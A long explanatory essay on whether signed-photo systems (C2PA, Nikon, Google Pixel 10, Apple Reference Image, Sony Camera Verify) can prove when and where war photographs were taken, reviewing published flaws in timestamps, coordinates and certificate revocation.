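Reuters says the signature allowed it "to verify that both the image and metadata are original". "Original" here means unchanged since the camera recorded them. Neither Reuters' report nor Simon's account describes anyone comparing the camera's clock with a reliable one, or its coordinates with an independently established position. The trial's two aims didn't require these checks. If the receiver had picked up false satellite signals, the camera would have signed the wrong coordinates, and every later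 step would have preserved them.

Starling Lab also mentions timestamps obtained from a server, which would be better than the camera's own clock. Simon does not describe the camera getting one at the moment of capture, and it could not have done so without a connection. Starling Lab may be referring to the registration after upload.

The trial's records could help establish when a picture was taken. The ledger entry gives a latest possible date, which is very close to the moment of capture when the photographer can send the picture within minutes. The signature gives an earliest possible date, because it can't be older than the camera that made it. A file from the 2014 fighting couldn't have carried a valid signature from a 2023 prototype, though someone could still have used the prototype to photograph a print of the old picture.

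No comparable limits exist for location. The best evidence for where Moura took her pictures is that Reuters sent her there and she can say where she stood. That is good evidence, but news agencies had the same kind of evidence before they bought signing cameras.

Starling has since acknowledged this weakness. In its 2020 trial with Reuters during the California presidential primary, a phone app hashed readings from the barometer, gyroscope and GPS. *Starling Lab establishing trust for humanity's data*, published by Filecoin, the storage network Starling used, said the result verified that a photograph was taken where and when Reuters said it was. But all these readings came from one device. Starling Lab's *5G Network Attestation*, about a 2024 project, accepts that a phone's owner can manipulate all of its metadata and concludes that location data recorded "solely by that mobile phone" is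 not enough. The project uses the mobile operator as an outside witness. The operator confirms which SIM card is making the request, and the phone can send a photograph's hash by text message when the connection is too weak to send the picture.

The same reasoning applies to a camera, which its owner also controls. Near a front line, though, there may be no working phone mast, and each side has little reason to trust a mobile operator from the other's country.

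### News agencies since the trial

Agence France-Presse (AFP) handled edits differently. Nikon announced trials within the agency's workflow in January 2024, and AFP used a prototype Nikon camera during that year's US elections. According to AFP (2025), the camera signed each picture in C2PA format and the agency kept the original on a secure server. Editors worked on a copy, to which AFP added an invisible watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels that links the copy to its original. Anyone can read the watermark and see the original with WeVerify, a browser plugin for fact-checkers that AFP helped develop. The agency compares this to checking a film negative.

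This is simpler for a reader than a log of edits, because she can see what a crop removed. The watermark is also meant to work after a platform has stripped the metadata. It depends on AFP keeping its server running and being honest about what it stores there. An election is also a much easier setting than a front line. According to Digital Camera World's *A Nikon prototype camera has helped Agence France-Presse verify photographs*, AFP called its video about the test "We witnessed it, we can prove it". The technology can prove that a picture is the one AFP stored, but the photographer still has to witness the event. Separately, a later Nikon model put a valid signature on a false image.

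Canon's technology has moved from prototypes into cameras on sale. Canon's *EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II* (2025) announced C2PA support for two professional models, at first only for registered news agencies. In May, Canon (2026) introduced a paid service for news organisations that issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Reuters again tested the signing and found that both cameras reliably produced signed records. Canon notes in a footnote that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock, and that it does not guarantee this matches the actual time. Canon also lists location among the signed data, without a similar warning.

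Reuters has also returned to video. In September 2026, Reuters and Sony (2026) demonstrated a system in which a camcorder signs footage as it records, and editors receive it in pieces, almost live, with the C2PA data still attached. If that data is stripped, editors can recover it using a watermark. The system would fill one of the gaps in the Ukrainian trial, but so far it has only been demonstrated at a trade fair in Amsterdam.

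Newsroom software lags behind cameras in supporting C2PA. Kodera (2026), in *AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine*, a Japanese article on a broadcasters' summit in Tokyo that October, reports that broadcasters are receiving more and more photographs with C2PA records. Adobe's Premiere supports the standard, but the specialist programs that broadcasters use to edit news do not. The article recommends that newsrooms measure how many records survive their own workflow.

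Permissible edits may now also add AI labels to photographs. In November 2026 the New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Adobe's programs write a C2PA label into the file when a photographer uses certain generative tools, and she can't switch it off. Adobe says this applies only to generative tools, but the news site The Verge reported that photographers can't always tell which tools use AI, and that even automated selection may now count. A small, honest correction to a picture of a bombed street could therefore add a label that people cite to deny the bombing. Keeping the previous version of Photoshop satisfies the newspaper's rule, but its generative tools may write labels too.

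## The Nikon Z6 III and Google Pixel 10: valid signatures on false images and false coordinates

Reuters ran its trial with six prototypes used by known people, but anyone can now buy cameras and phones that sign pictures. In August 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera with new firmware, and Google announced its Pixel 10 phones, whose camera app signs photographs. By April 2026 outsiders had got the Nikon to sign a picture it had not taken, and researchers had changed the coordinates in a Pixel file while its signature remained valid.

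### How the Nikon came to sign an AI image

Nikon released the firmware on 27 August. Nikon (2025) told owners that signing would let them prove that a photograph came from a Nikon camera and, with suitable editing software, that nobody had made misleading edits. A log of edits cannot prove the second claim. Owners had to register with Nikon's cloud service, apply for a certificate and load it onto the camera. Nikon also added a reminder to set the camera's date and time before connecting to the cloud, so owners were still responsible for setting the clock.

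Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), a fan-site post of 3 September, contains a report by a reader, Adam Horshack. He had two Z6 III cameras and had enabled signing on only one. That camera's multiple exposure feature, which blends several shots into one picture, accepted a shot from the other camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* explains that everything visible in the blended picture, the words "Hacked by Horshack!", came from the camera without a certificate. The signing camera still signed the picture, and an online checking tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe founded to promote signed records of this kind, accepted it as genuine.

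In the following weeks Horshack got the camera to sign a picture of a pug flying an airliner, which he had made with Google's Gemini. The signed picture was almost monochrome, which he blamed on his own rough colour conversion, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The camera had signed a digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen displaying it. This is worse because a photograph of a screen often contains traces of the screen that an analyst can find.

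Horshack had not broken the cryptography, and he described features like multiple exposure as "soft targets" around it. C2PA had described a related attack in its published threat model, in which someone feeds false data to a camera's processor to make it sign a fake. That attacker tampers with the hardware, whereas Horshack used a feature in the camera's menu. Nikon had evidently considered pictures that the camera makes from existing files, because it explained in a footnote to its announcement that the camera adds no provenance information to images edited in-camera, but it seems to have overlooked multiple exposure.

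An old photograph of a bombed street could have gone through the camera in the same way and come out with a valid signature and a new date. eyeWitness blocks imported files to prevent this.

### Suspension and revocation

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced that it was suspending the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces the notice. But the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that a camera that already had a certificate kept signing images until it next connected to Nikon's cloud, which removed the certificate. A photographer near a front line with no connection could have kept producing signed images for weeks after Nikon stopped vouching for them.

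Later that month Nikon emailed everyone who had registered to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Nikon almost certainly revoked the certificate in September 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security study of C2PA by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) and the US National Security Agency, with Neal Krawetz, who runs FotoForensics, dates the revocation to November. But Nikon's email went out in the week before 22 September, and PetaPixel's article about it reports that Horshack's pictures already failed when he forced the checking software to look up the certificate's status, which could only happen if Nikon had revoked it by then. Golaszewski and colleagues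 also write that a validator was still accepting the pug "over six months" after the revocation. That fits September but not November, because their paper is dated 23 April 2026.

The revocation also affected honest owners, because their pictures had the same kind of signature as the false ones and Nikon could not withdraw trust from one group alone. A trusted timestamp normally preserves trust in pictures signed before a key was stolen, but this flaw was in the firmware from its first day, so no signatures predated it. A press photographer who had signed three weeks of work lost the proof for all of it.

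### Why validators went on accepting the pug

C2PA's public software can check whether a maker has revoked a certificate. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools left this check off by default, and that Horshack had asked the developers of one of them, c2patool, to change this. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, a column on the German technology site heise online, also notes that other checking sites continued to accept his images. More than six months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tried two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the pug's signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

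C2PA lets validators skip checking a certificate's status for privacy reasons. Software usually checks through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), asking the issuing authority about that one certificate. The authority then learns that somebody is looking at a particular picture, and when, which an investigator with footage of a killing may not want anyone to know. C2PA (2025), a paper answering common criticisms, recommends that the camera or editing program fetch the status at signing and store it in the manifest, or that somebody add it later if the device was offline.

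This also protects old evidence, since a manifest can still validate after the maker revokes the certificate for a later problem. But a status stored at signing can't reveal a flaw found a week later. Every picture from the Z6 III's first days, genuine or false, could have included proof that its certificate was in good standing. C2PA's threat model is also inconsistent about revocation. It defines a record as valid only if nobody has revoked the signature, but elsewhere treats the information needed to establish this as optional.

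Golaszewski and colleagues think the privacy argument favours certificate revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. The checker downloads the whole list and searches it on her own computer, so nobody learns which picture she is checking. This looks better for an investigator, although the list could become very long if a maker had to revoke certificates for phones that, like Google's, use a new one for every photograph.

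### The Pixel 10's key, clock and coordinates

The Pixel 10 protects its signing key much more thoroughly than a camera that stores the key in its firmware. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that the phone's security chip creates the secret key and holds it in storage designed to resist extraction. Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate, it checks evidence from the hardware that the phone is genuine, that it started up with approved software, and that the request comes from the real camera app. Google doesn't ask for a user account, so it can check the phone without learning who owns it. The app has Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating C2PA has defined so far.

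The phone also protects against the mistake made by the photographer in the invented example, who set her camera's date a day behind. It keeps a second clock in a secure area that the owner's settings can't reach. This clock synchronises with a trusted source whenever the phone is online and keeps running offline, so the phone can issue its own signed timestamp when she takes a photo. The feature would be at least as useful in a besieged city as at the remote waterfall in Lynch and Hanna's example. However, someone who switches her phone off to save the battery during a blackout loses the offline clock, presumably until she is next online.

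Because the timestamp comes from the same phone as the picture, a checker has to trust Google's hardware for both. At first, not all validators did. Bray (2025), in slides for a conference of the news standards body IPTC, noted that the timestamp on a Pixel 10 picture showed as "untrusted". C2PA keeps a separate list of approved timestamp services, and the most likely explanation is that Google's service was not yet on the list his software used.

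The coordinates had no such protection. Version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, from May 2025, allows a device to leave ordinary metadata such as EXIF out of the hash that binds the manifest to the file. Google's phone excluded its GPS data in this way. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro. The signature remained valid, and ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location.

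Nikon's failure was a bug, but the Pixel complied with the standard, as UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the abstract of a talk by two of the study's authors, acknowledges. The signature on a Pixel photograph does not cover the coordinates, so they deserve no more trust than those in any other file, though a reader who sees a valid signature and a location in the same window will naturally assume that one covers the other. Somebody could change the coordinates on a genuine picture of a ruined apartment block to place it in another town, and the signature would remain valid. A false location is one of the most common errors in misleading war posts. Canon's 2023 prototype covered the pixels and the EXIF data with a single hash, so the same change would have broken its signature.

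### Privacy and the exclusion range

The exclusion range exists largely so that people can remove sensitive data later. A photographer in an occupied town may need to delete her location before she sends a picture to anyone. If the hash covered the coordinates, deleting them would break the signature, and she would have to choose between protecting herself and keeping a valid signature.

If anyone can empty a location field without detection, anyone can also refill it. C2PA already has a way to allow removal without allowing substitution, which it calls redaction. If the location is a statement inside the manifest, a later manifest can record that someone has removed it, but nobody can alter it unnoticed. Redaction requires software that supports the standard, whereas many ordinary programs can clear an EXIF field, which may be why a phone maker would prefer the exclusion range. Golaszewski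 and colleagues propose additional signatures instead. With a separate signature on the location, for instance, a photographer could delete both and leave the rest of the record intact, but a substituted location would be detected.

Google's other privacy measure, a new key and certificate for every photograph, works less well than Lynch and Hanna suggest. They write that it makes linking two images "cryptographically impossible", which is true of the keys. But *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the UMBC study with research on surveillance risks and reports that the manifests still contained consistent details, such as the versions of editing tools and the order of edits, that were enough to link pictures to one device.

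Checking a picture can also expose the person who checks it. Websites that validate uploaded files receive the whole file, its metadata and the user's internet address. According to McCollum, the UMBC researchers found that even a tool that ran the check on the user's own machine contacted a server once a minute while it was open. Skipping the revocation check may therefore add little privacy for someone who uses one of these tools.

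### Five security goals

C2PA makes two security claims for its system, and Golaszewski and colleagues add three goals they think any such system needs. They conclude that the standard and the products built on it achieve none of the five.

| Goal | What it requires | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity (C2PA's own) | A conforming validator detects tampering with the signed record | Validators may accept records made with compromised keys |
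| Weak file integrity (C2PA's own) | A conforming validator detects changes to the file outside the exclusion range | The same |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp | Someone can replace the timestamp |
| Validator consistency | Conforming validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict | Tools contradicted each other about the same image |
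| Strong file integrity | A conforming validator detects a change to any part of the file, ordinary metadata included | The Pixel's coordinates could be changed |

The timestamp finding comes from what they call the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe the messages between the parties mathematically, and a program works through the ways the exchange could go when an adversary can intercept and replace messages. They tested whether a validator that has accepted a record always holds the same values as the device that made it. This was true for the statements in the manifest but not for the timestamp.

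The reason lies in the order of the steps. Write $m$ for everything the device signs, meaning the statements and the image's hash. The device makes a signature $\sigma$ with its key $K$, and the timestamp service then signs a hash $h$ of that signature together with the time $t$, using its own key $T$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_K(m), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Sign}_T\big(h(\sigma),\, t\big)$$

The timestamp $\tau$ refers to the signature, but nothing in $m$ refers to the timestamp. Another genuine timestamp for the same signature is therefore equally valid, and a validator cannot determine which came first. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on an image, and C2PA validators showed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

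How much harm this does depends on how people read the date. In the example of the burnt-out bus, the photographer's timestamp showed that the record existed by 19:40 on 3 March. If somebody replaced it with a June timestamp, the new one would still be true, because the record did exist by June. An honest service stamps only the current time, so a replacement can make a picture look newer but not older. It could, however, make a genuine picture of an air strike look as though someone signed it three months late, which would help a government that denies the strike. If the camera's maker had meanwhile revoked its certificates because of a theft in May, the June date would also make the bus photograph suspect.

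Golaszewski and colleagues suggest including timestamped statements in the signed data, so that nobody could swap them without breaking the signature. This would also help date a picture by setting an earliest time for the signature, since nobody can sign a timestamp before it exists.

Their verdict that C2PA meets none of its goals is harsher than the formal analysis alone supports. Two months earlier, the abstract for the talk said that C2PA "achieves its limited goal" of making tampering with the statements evident. The difference is whether keys can be stolen or misused. C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers don't have the secret keys, though they may try to get them, and under that assumption the statements were well protected in the formal models. If a key is compromised and validators don't check for revocation, no guarantee is left. The harsher verdict is fair in practice, because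 the Z6 III had been able to sign for only a week when Horshack showed that it would sign a picture from another camera.

### Validators that disagree and records that expire

Two validators can follow the C2PA standard and still give different answers about the same file. The standard requires a validator to support at least one version of the specification. The validator may ignore anything from a version it doesn't support and process the rest of the file as usual. Older manifests did not record which version they followed, so a validator might be unable to identify what it had skipped. Golaszewski and colleagues found that tools disagreed even about whether an image was AI-generated. A newsroom and a foreign ministry could therefore reach opposite conclusions about one photograph, each truthfully citing a validator that conforms to the standard.

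C2PA runs a conformance programme that approves signing devices, validators and certificate authorities, and says the programme is open to third-party testing. The programme has detailed security requirements for signing products. Golaszewski and colleagues examined an early version and found no equivalent requirements for validators. They also found that approval depended largely on what makers reported about their own products, and that nobody examined the code.

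Some authentic records no longer validate. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. War crimes cases take much longer. The Bukavu verdict came more than six years after the massacres. C2PA's remedy is a trusted timestamp, which someone can add after signing if the certificate has not yet expired. Long-term evidence therefore depends on the timestamp, which makes its weak connection to the record more worrying.

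### What C2PA and Google have changed

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA dates to December 2025, adopted some of their suggestions. Their summary does not list these suggestions, but C2PA's version history gives a good indication of them. Version 2.3 addresses their complaint about missing version information by letting a signing device optionally declare which version it used. It also clarifies how validators should handle OCSP responses. However, it runs contrary to their position on the exclusion range by allowing exclusions in another hashing method.

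Google's improvement is less clear. According to the February abstract, the first Pixel 10 software left EXIF metadata out of the signed claims, so Google probably began signing some of it later. The coordinates were still unsigned in the example the researchers published in April. They write that version 2.4 of the standard, also from April, addressed none of their concerns. Revocation checking remained optional, the timestamp could still be replaced, and a signed file could still have an unprotected location.

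Neither C2PA nor Google appears to have published a direct reply to the study. The nearest thing is a C2PA paper from September 2025, seven months before the study, which states that Content Credentials do not indicate whether provenance data is "true". A validator checks whether the data is well formed, untampered with and signed by someone on a trusted list. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes the same limit and cites joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies that legitimate signers can still sign misleading statements.

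This disclaimer is a fair answer to anyone who expects a signature to detect a staged scene. It even covers Horshack's pug, since validators were never meant to judge whether the camera had really taken the picture, though few readers would guess that it extends that far. It doesn't cover the Pixel's coordinates, because someone had tampered with them and the validator displayed them anyway. The same C2PA paper describes the hash as "ensuring that any changes to the asset will invalidate the Manifest". That had not been true of every file since version 2.2, released four months earlier.

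### Microsoft's case for showing only signed data

Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, have proposed a rule that would have prevented the Pixel result. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public checking tools show only what they can confirm with high confidence, meaning either a valid manifest whose hash matches the file or an invisible watermark that leads to such a manifest on a server. Weaker clues would go to forensic investigators, who know how those clues can fail.

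One of the researchers' scenarios resembles the most common kind of false war picture. A camera writes unsigned metadata, and someone changes the date so that a current event looks old or an old catastrophe looks new. A tool that reads EXIF data displays the false date, while a tool that shows only signed metadata displays no date, so it doesn't support the deception. The researchers fear that California's AI Transparency Act may require large platforms to display such altered, unsigned metadata. As the law stood when they wrote, those platforms would have to show users certain provenance data from January 2027.

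Their scenario treats signed and unsigned files as separate cases, but a Pixel photograph contains both signed and unsigned data. To apply the rule to such a photograph, a validator would have to hide the location and show the rest. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather protect the whole file. Hiding the location is quicker because it requires changing only the checking software, not every phone.

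The rule would not have caught the pug picture, because its signature was valid. Young and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an attacker signs an AI image with a certificate stolen from a device. Their answer works only if someone reports the theft and the validator has an up-to-date list of trusted signers. Nikon announced the problem and revoked the certificates within weeks, but validators still accepted the picture.

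They also write that high-confidence results "aren't feasible" when a conventional offline camera adds the record, because the owner controls the camera. Phones do better, since Android and iOS can usually detect when someone has taken over the system, and some professional cameras may have secure chips. Even so, they expect nation states to be able to defeat signatures, watermarks and image fingerprinting, and states are among the most likely forgers in a war.

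The rule would disadvantage people who film without any of this equipment. Young and colleagues recognise that as signed pictures become common, viewers may grow suspicious of unsigned ones, including a bystander's video of an atrocity. They suggest that tools might then need to say when they can't establish a file's history, and that viewers would have to rely on other evidence. A photographer with a Pixel would be somewhat better off, because under Microsoft's rule her picture would have a signed record of the time but not the place. Apple has since designed a system that does much the same.

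## Apple Reference Image and Sony Camera Verify: proof of time without proof of place

Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September and said buyers could now prove that their photographs were authentic. The feature, Apple Reference Image, uses a new sensor in the phone's main camera that signs what it records. Apple did not adopt C2PA. In a technical paper six days later, Apple (2026) argued that C2PA systems attach their record after capture, when someone may already have tampered with the picture, and that C2PA credentials can tie a picture to one device or person.

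The Nikon Z6 III supports the point about tampering, because it signed any image its own software supplied, including one taken with another camera. A sensor that signed its own readings would not have done that. The point about identity applies less to Google's Pixel 10, which uses a new certificate for every photograph, although researchers could still link its pictures through other details in the record.

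### From sensor to digital negative

Sam Gregory worked at WITNESS on early apps for trustworthy capture and later on C2PA's guiding principles, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own pair of keys when it first starts up on the production line and never releases the secret key. Apple certifies only the public key, so it has no store of secret keys to steal.

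The photographer switches the feature on in the phone's settings and then selects Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor restarts in a state in which its firmware can't alter the readings. When she takes a picture, the sensor signs the raw readings before they reach the phone's operating system. The signature also covers the metadata the sensor produces and a token showing the earliest time the picture could have been taken.

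The Secure Enclave, a separate security chip in the phone, signs facts about the picture that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length, the exposure and the edges of any digital zoom. This second signature cannot change the pixels. Finally, the phone obtains another token, which sets the latest time the picture could have been taken.

Apple calls the resulting file a secure digital negative. Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, an article on the Swiss site macprime, reports that it is a DNG file, a common format for raw photographs, and that the phone links it to the ordinary photograph taken at the same moment. Each point on a camera sensor normally measures only one colour, and software has to work out the others from neighbouring points, a step known as demosaicing. Apple doesn't demosaic the negative on the phone because someone who had taken over the operating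 system could alter the picture during processing.

### Development and revocation

The photographer can leave the negative on her phone indefinitely or pass it on undeveloped. If she develops it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says even its own staff can't see inside. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) lists the checks that follow. The servers verify both signatures and confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same iPhone and that approved software is handling the image. A neural network then scores how closely the readings match the physical behaviour of Apple's sensors.

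The servers turn the negative into a JPEG only after that, with as little processing as possible, and then add Apple's signature. The signature combines RSA-3072 with the newer ML-DSA-87, so it should remain secure even if quantum computers one day break RSA. This is useful in war crimes cases, which can take decades.

The photographer can edit the ordinary photograph as she likes and show the reference image beside it. If she erases a person, that person still appears in the reference image. This handles permissible edits more simply than the log in Reuters' Ukrainian trial, and is similar to AFP's practice of keeping originals on its server. But if an edit protects somebody, for example by blurring a witness's face, she can't publish the reference image without revealing what she hid.

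After development, the phone moves the negative to its deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the photographer recovers it. An investigator would probably want her to keep it, since an expert could use the raw readings to check Apple's work. But the device's signatures in the file also identify the particular phone, so a photographer at risk has a reason to let it be erased.

Apple can revoke a single photograph or all the photographs from one sensor, according to Apple's paper as quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Gregory explains that Apple also keeps a running score for each sensor and can revoke all its photographs if they drift too far from what the hardware should produce. TechSpot adds that Apple doesn't need to see the photographs to do this. If a forger extracted the key from one iPhone sensor, Apple could withdraw trust from that sensor alone, whereas Nikon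 had to invalidate every certificate it had issued, including those of honest owners.

The scoring model is secret. Gregory finds this defensible because publishing it would help forgers, but a photographer whose pictures Apple revoked by mistake, or a defendant who thought a picture had wrongly passed, would have little basis for challenging the result. Revocation also works only if the viewing software checks for it, and validators went on accepting Nikon's signed pug image after revocation. This is easier for Apple because it writes the main viewing software, though other companies' apps can also display reference images.

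### A time window instead of a clock reading

In its paper, Apple criticises earlier systems for taking the time from the device's operating system. That criticism doesn't apply to Google's Pixel 10, which has a clock that its owner can't reach. Apple's solution still differs from Google's because it doesn't require a reader to trust any clock inside the phone.

While the phone is online, it regularly asks Apple's timestamp service for a token, a signed statement of the current time, and keeps the most recent one. Apple puts the average interval at 15 minutes worldwide, depending on the network. The sensor includes this token in what it signs when the photographer takes a picture. Nobody could have had the token before Apple issued it, so the signed picture can't be older than the token. After capture the phone requests another, which shows that the signed picture existed by then. (C2PA's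 timestamp, which researchers were able to replace, sets only the latest time.) Apple guarantees that the capture fell between the two:

$$t_{\text{last token}} \;\le\; t_{\text{capture}} \;\le\; t_{\text{next token}}$$

Suppose the phone receives a token at 10:05 and loses its connection a few minutes later. The photographer takes a picture of a burning market at 10:12 and doesn't reach a working network until 18:40. The record proves only that she took it between 10:05 and 18:40, even if the phone's clock showed 10:12.

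| Network | Last token | Photograph | Next token | Proven window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10:05 | 10:12 | 10:12 | 7 minutes |
| Fails just before the photograph | 10:05 | 10:12 | 18:40 the same day | 8 hours 35 minutes |
| Already down for two days | Monday 10:05 | Wednesday 10:12 | Friday 18:40 | 4 days 8 hours 35 minutes |

A network outage before the photograph moves the start of the window earlier, and an outage afterwards moves the end later. In a besieged town with no network for a month, the window could be a month wide. If Apple can't verify the earlier token, it sets the start at 31 March 2026, because the feature did not exist before then. A picture taken that December would then have a window of more than eight months.

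How much the width of the window matters depends on the dispute. If a government says the market fire dates from the previous year's fighting, even the four-day window disproves the claim. Pictures passed off as new war scenes are often months or years old, like those of the 2015 warehouse fire in China that reappeared as Tel Aviv, so a wide window would still expose many of them. But a window from 10:05 to 18:40 can't settle whether the market was already burning when aircraft struck at 14:00, because the picture could have been taken at any time in that window.

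The window would have helped the photographer in the invented example, whose camera clock was a day behind when she photographed the burnt-out bus on 3 March. A token from 13:50 that day would have proved that she could not have taken the picture on 2 March, whatever date her camera recorded. The Pixel's protected clock would have been more useful during a long outage. But for a court that doubts the phone's owner, a wider range from an outside service is probably safer evidence than an exact time from a clock inside the phone.

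### No signature for the place

Apple's signatures cover a reference image's pixels, capture settings and time window, but not its location, so they cannot show whether a ruined house is in Kharkiv or Gaza. The ordinary photograph beside it may contain coordinates if the phone's owner allows that, but these are EXIF data, which anyone can edit. Someone who sees the two pictures side by side could easily assume that Apple vouches for the coordinates as well.

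Gregory welcomes the omission of location, which he describes as inaccurate and potentially harmful to privacy. He also credits Apple with a system that doesn't make trust in an image depend on the photographer's identity. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, and outsiders are not supposed to be able to tell whether two came from the same phone. The phone also requests time tokens through a route that hides its internet address from the timestamp service. A photographer in an occupied town can therefore publish a picture and its proof without revealing where she stood.

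His point about accuracy also holds, since a signature on a wrong position may only make people trust it more.

The missing location matters a good deal to a war crimes investigator, however, because she has to establish which village a picture shows and often which side held it that day. False location claims were very common in the Israeli study of the June 2025 war, and Apple's record wouldn't expose any that used a recent picture. In the Gbagbo trial at the ICC, the prosecution's video came from Kenya and was years old. A reliable time window would have revealed the mistake, but not if the video had been made in Kenya in the same week as the events in Côte d'Ivoire.

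Apple could have offered signed coordinates as an option, with the separate, deletable signature that Golaszewski and colleagues proposed for C2PA. That would address the privacy objection, at least for people who remember to delete the coordinates, but not the accuracy objection. eyeWitness, by contrast, collects as much evidence of place as it can, which makes sense for people who have already decided to give their footage to lawyers. Apple is designing for people who may post a picture publicly within minutes. Gregory's preference seems right as a default for them, but investigators' needs justify offering signed coordinates as an option.

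### Who can make one

Reference Image works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max, not the telephoto camera that a photographer might use to keep her distance. It covers only photographs, and much disputed war footage is video. The owner also has to turn it on beforehand, so a bystander who grabs her phone as a missile lands will probably use the normal mode.

MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. People in the European Union could develop and view reference images at launch but couldn't capture them. Viewing one requires an Apple device with the 2026 operating systems, though Gregory reports that Apple promises viewing software from other companies. Until then, a court clerk with only a Windows computer can't check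 a reference image herself.

Most of all, the proof depends on Apple, which designed the sensor, certified its key, issued both time tokens, developed the picture, scored it for fraud, signed the result and alone decides what to revoke. Reuters' 2023 trial, by contrast, registered its pictures on several public ledgers so that no single company could rewrite the record. Apple's main concession to outsiders is that experts can inspect the server software, and a tamper-resistant public log lists every version in use. Experts can therefore check how the servers treat a picture, but they still have to trust Apple's clock and keys. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises a related complaint from developers that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud working as Apple describes.

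### Sony's Camera Verify

Sony began trials of its signing system with news organisations in 2023. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened one part of the system, Camera Verify, to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. A photographer needs one of ten compatible cameras and a licence costing $24.99 a year. When she uploads a signed photograph, Sony issues a web report that she can link to. A link in a post survives when a social network strips the picture's metadata, but it is lost if somebody reposts the picture without it.

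The report can show that a Sony camera took the picture, whether the subject was three-dimensional, any edits, who issued the report, and the date and time of capture. The photographer chooses which items to display, apart from some compulsory ones. Sony does not list location among the items on *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its page for photographers, or among the checks it offers newsrooms. Sony's record, like Apple's, therefore proves the time but not the place, though it can name the photographer, which Apple avoids. A court would welcome a name because the photographer can testify, but someone photographing soldiers who control her town might not want to be identified.

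Sony's system accommodates edits better than Apple's. A photographer can show what kinds of changes she made without releasing the original, so she could blur a witness's face and still share a report. For newsrooms, Sony's analysis also marks the altered areas of a still photograph and estimates the amount of cropping or brightening, which helps an editor judge whether the changes were fair.

The time comes from a server, which avoids the problem of clocks set by hand, and the version of Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for news organisations describes it as "tamper-proof". But Sony gives a single time and does not explain how a camera keeps it during days without a connection. If the camera counts forward from its last contact with the server, the time is only as accurate as the camera's internal clock. Apple's time window at least widens visibly the longer the phone goes without contact.

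Full verification also depends on Sony, because other C2PA software can read the edit history but only Sony's service, which news organisations pay for, can run the depth check. Sony's free camera certificate doesn't guarantee that other software will treat the C2PA signature as valid, so a photographer who wants that must get a certificate from an authority on the C2PA list. Individuals can verify only still photographs. News organisations can also verify video, which Sony added to Camera Verify in March 2026, and can trim a long clip without losing its signature.

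### Photographs of screens

Recapture means photographing a screen or a print so that a genuine camera records a false scene. The camera's signature is valid because the camera did take that picture. Sony acknowledges that a signature alone can't distinguish a real subject from an image on a high-definition monitor, and it designed the depth check to tell them apart.

The camera records depth and the picture on the same sensor, through the same lens. A street might have a kerb two metres away, a car at ten and a building at forty, while a screen showing that street is flat. Because the depth and the picture share a line of sight, they should describe the same thing, which might not be true if a separate sensor beside the lens measured depth.

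Stout notes that the system's results are sometimes inconclusive. Distance is a likely cause, since differences in depth become very hard to measure when everything is far away. The check may therefore be inconclusive for a column of smoke on the horizon, photographed from several kilometres away, which is a common subject in war. Readers will need to know that an inconclusive result should not count against the photographer.

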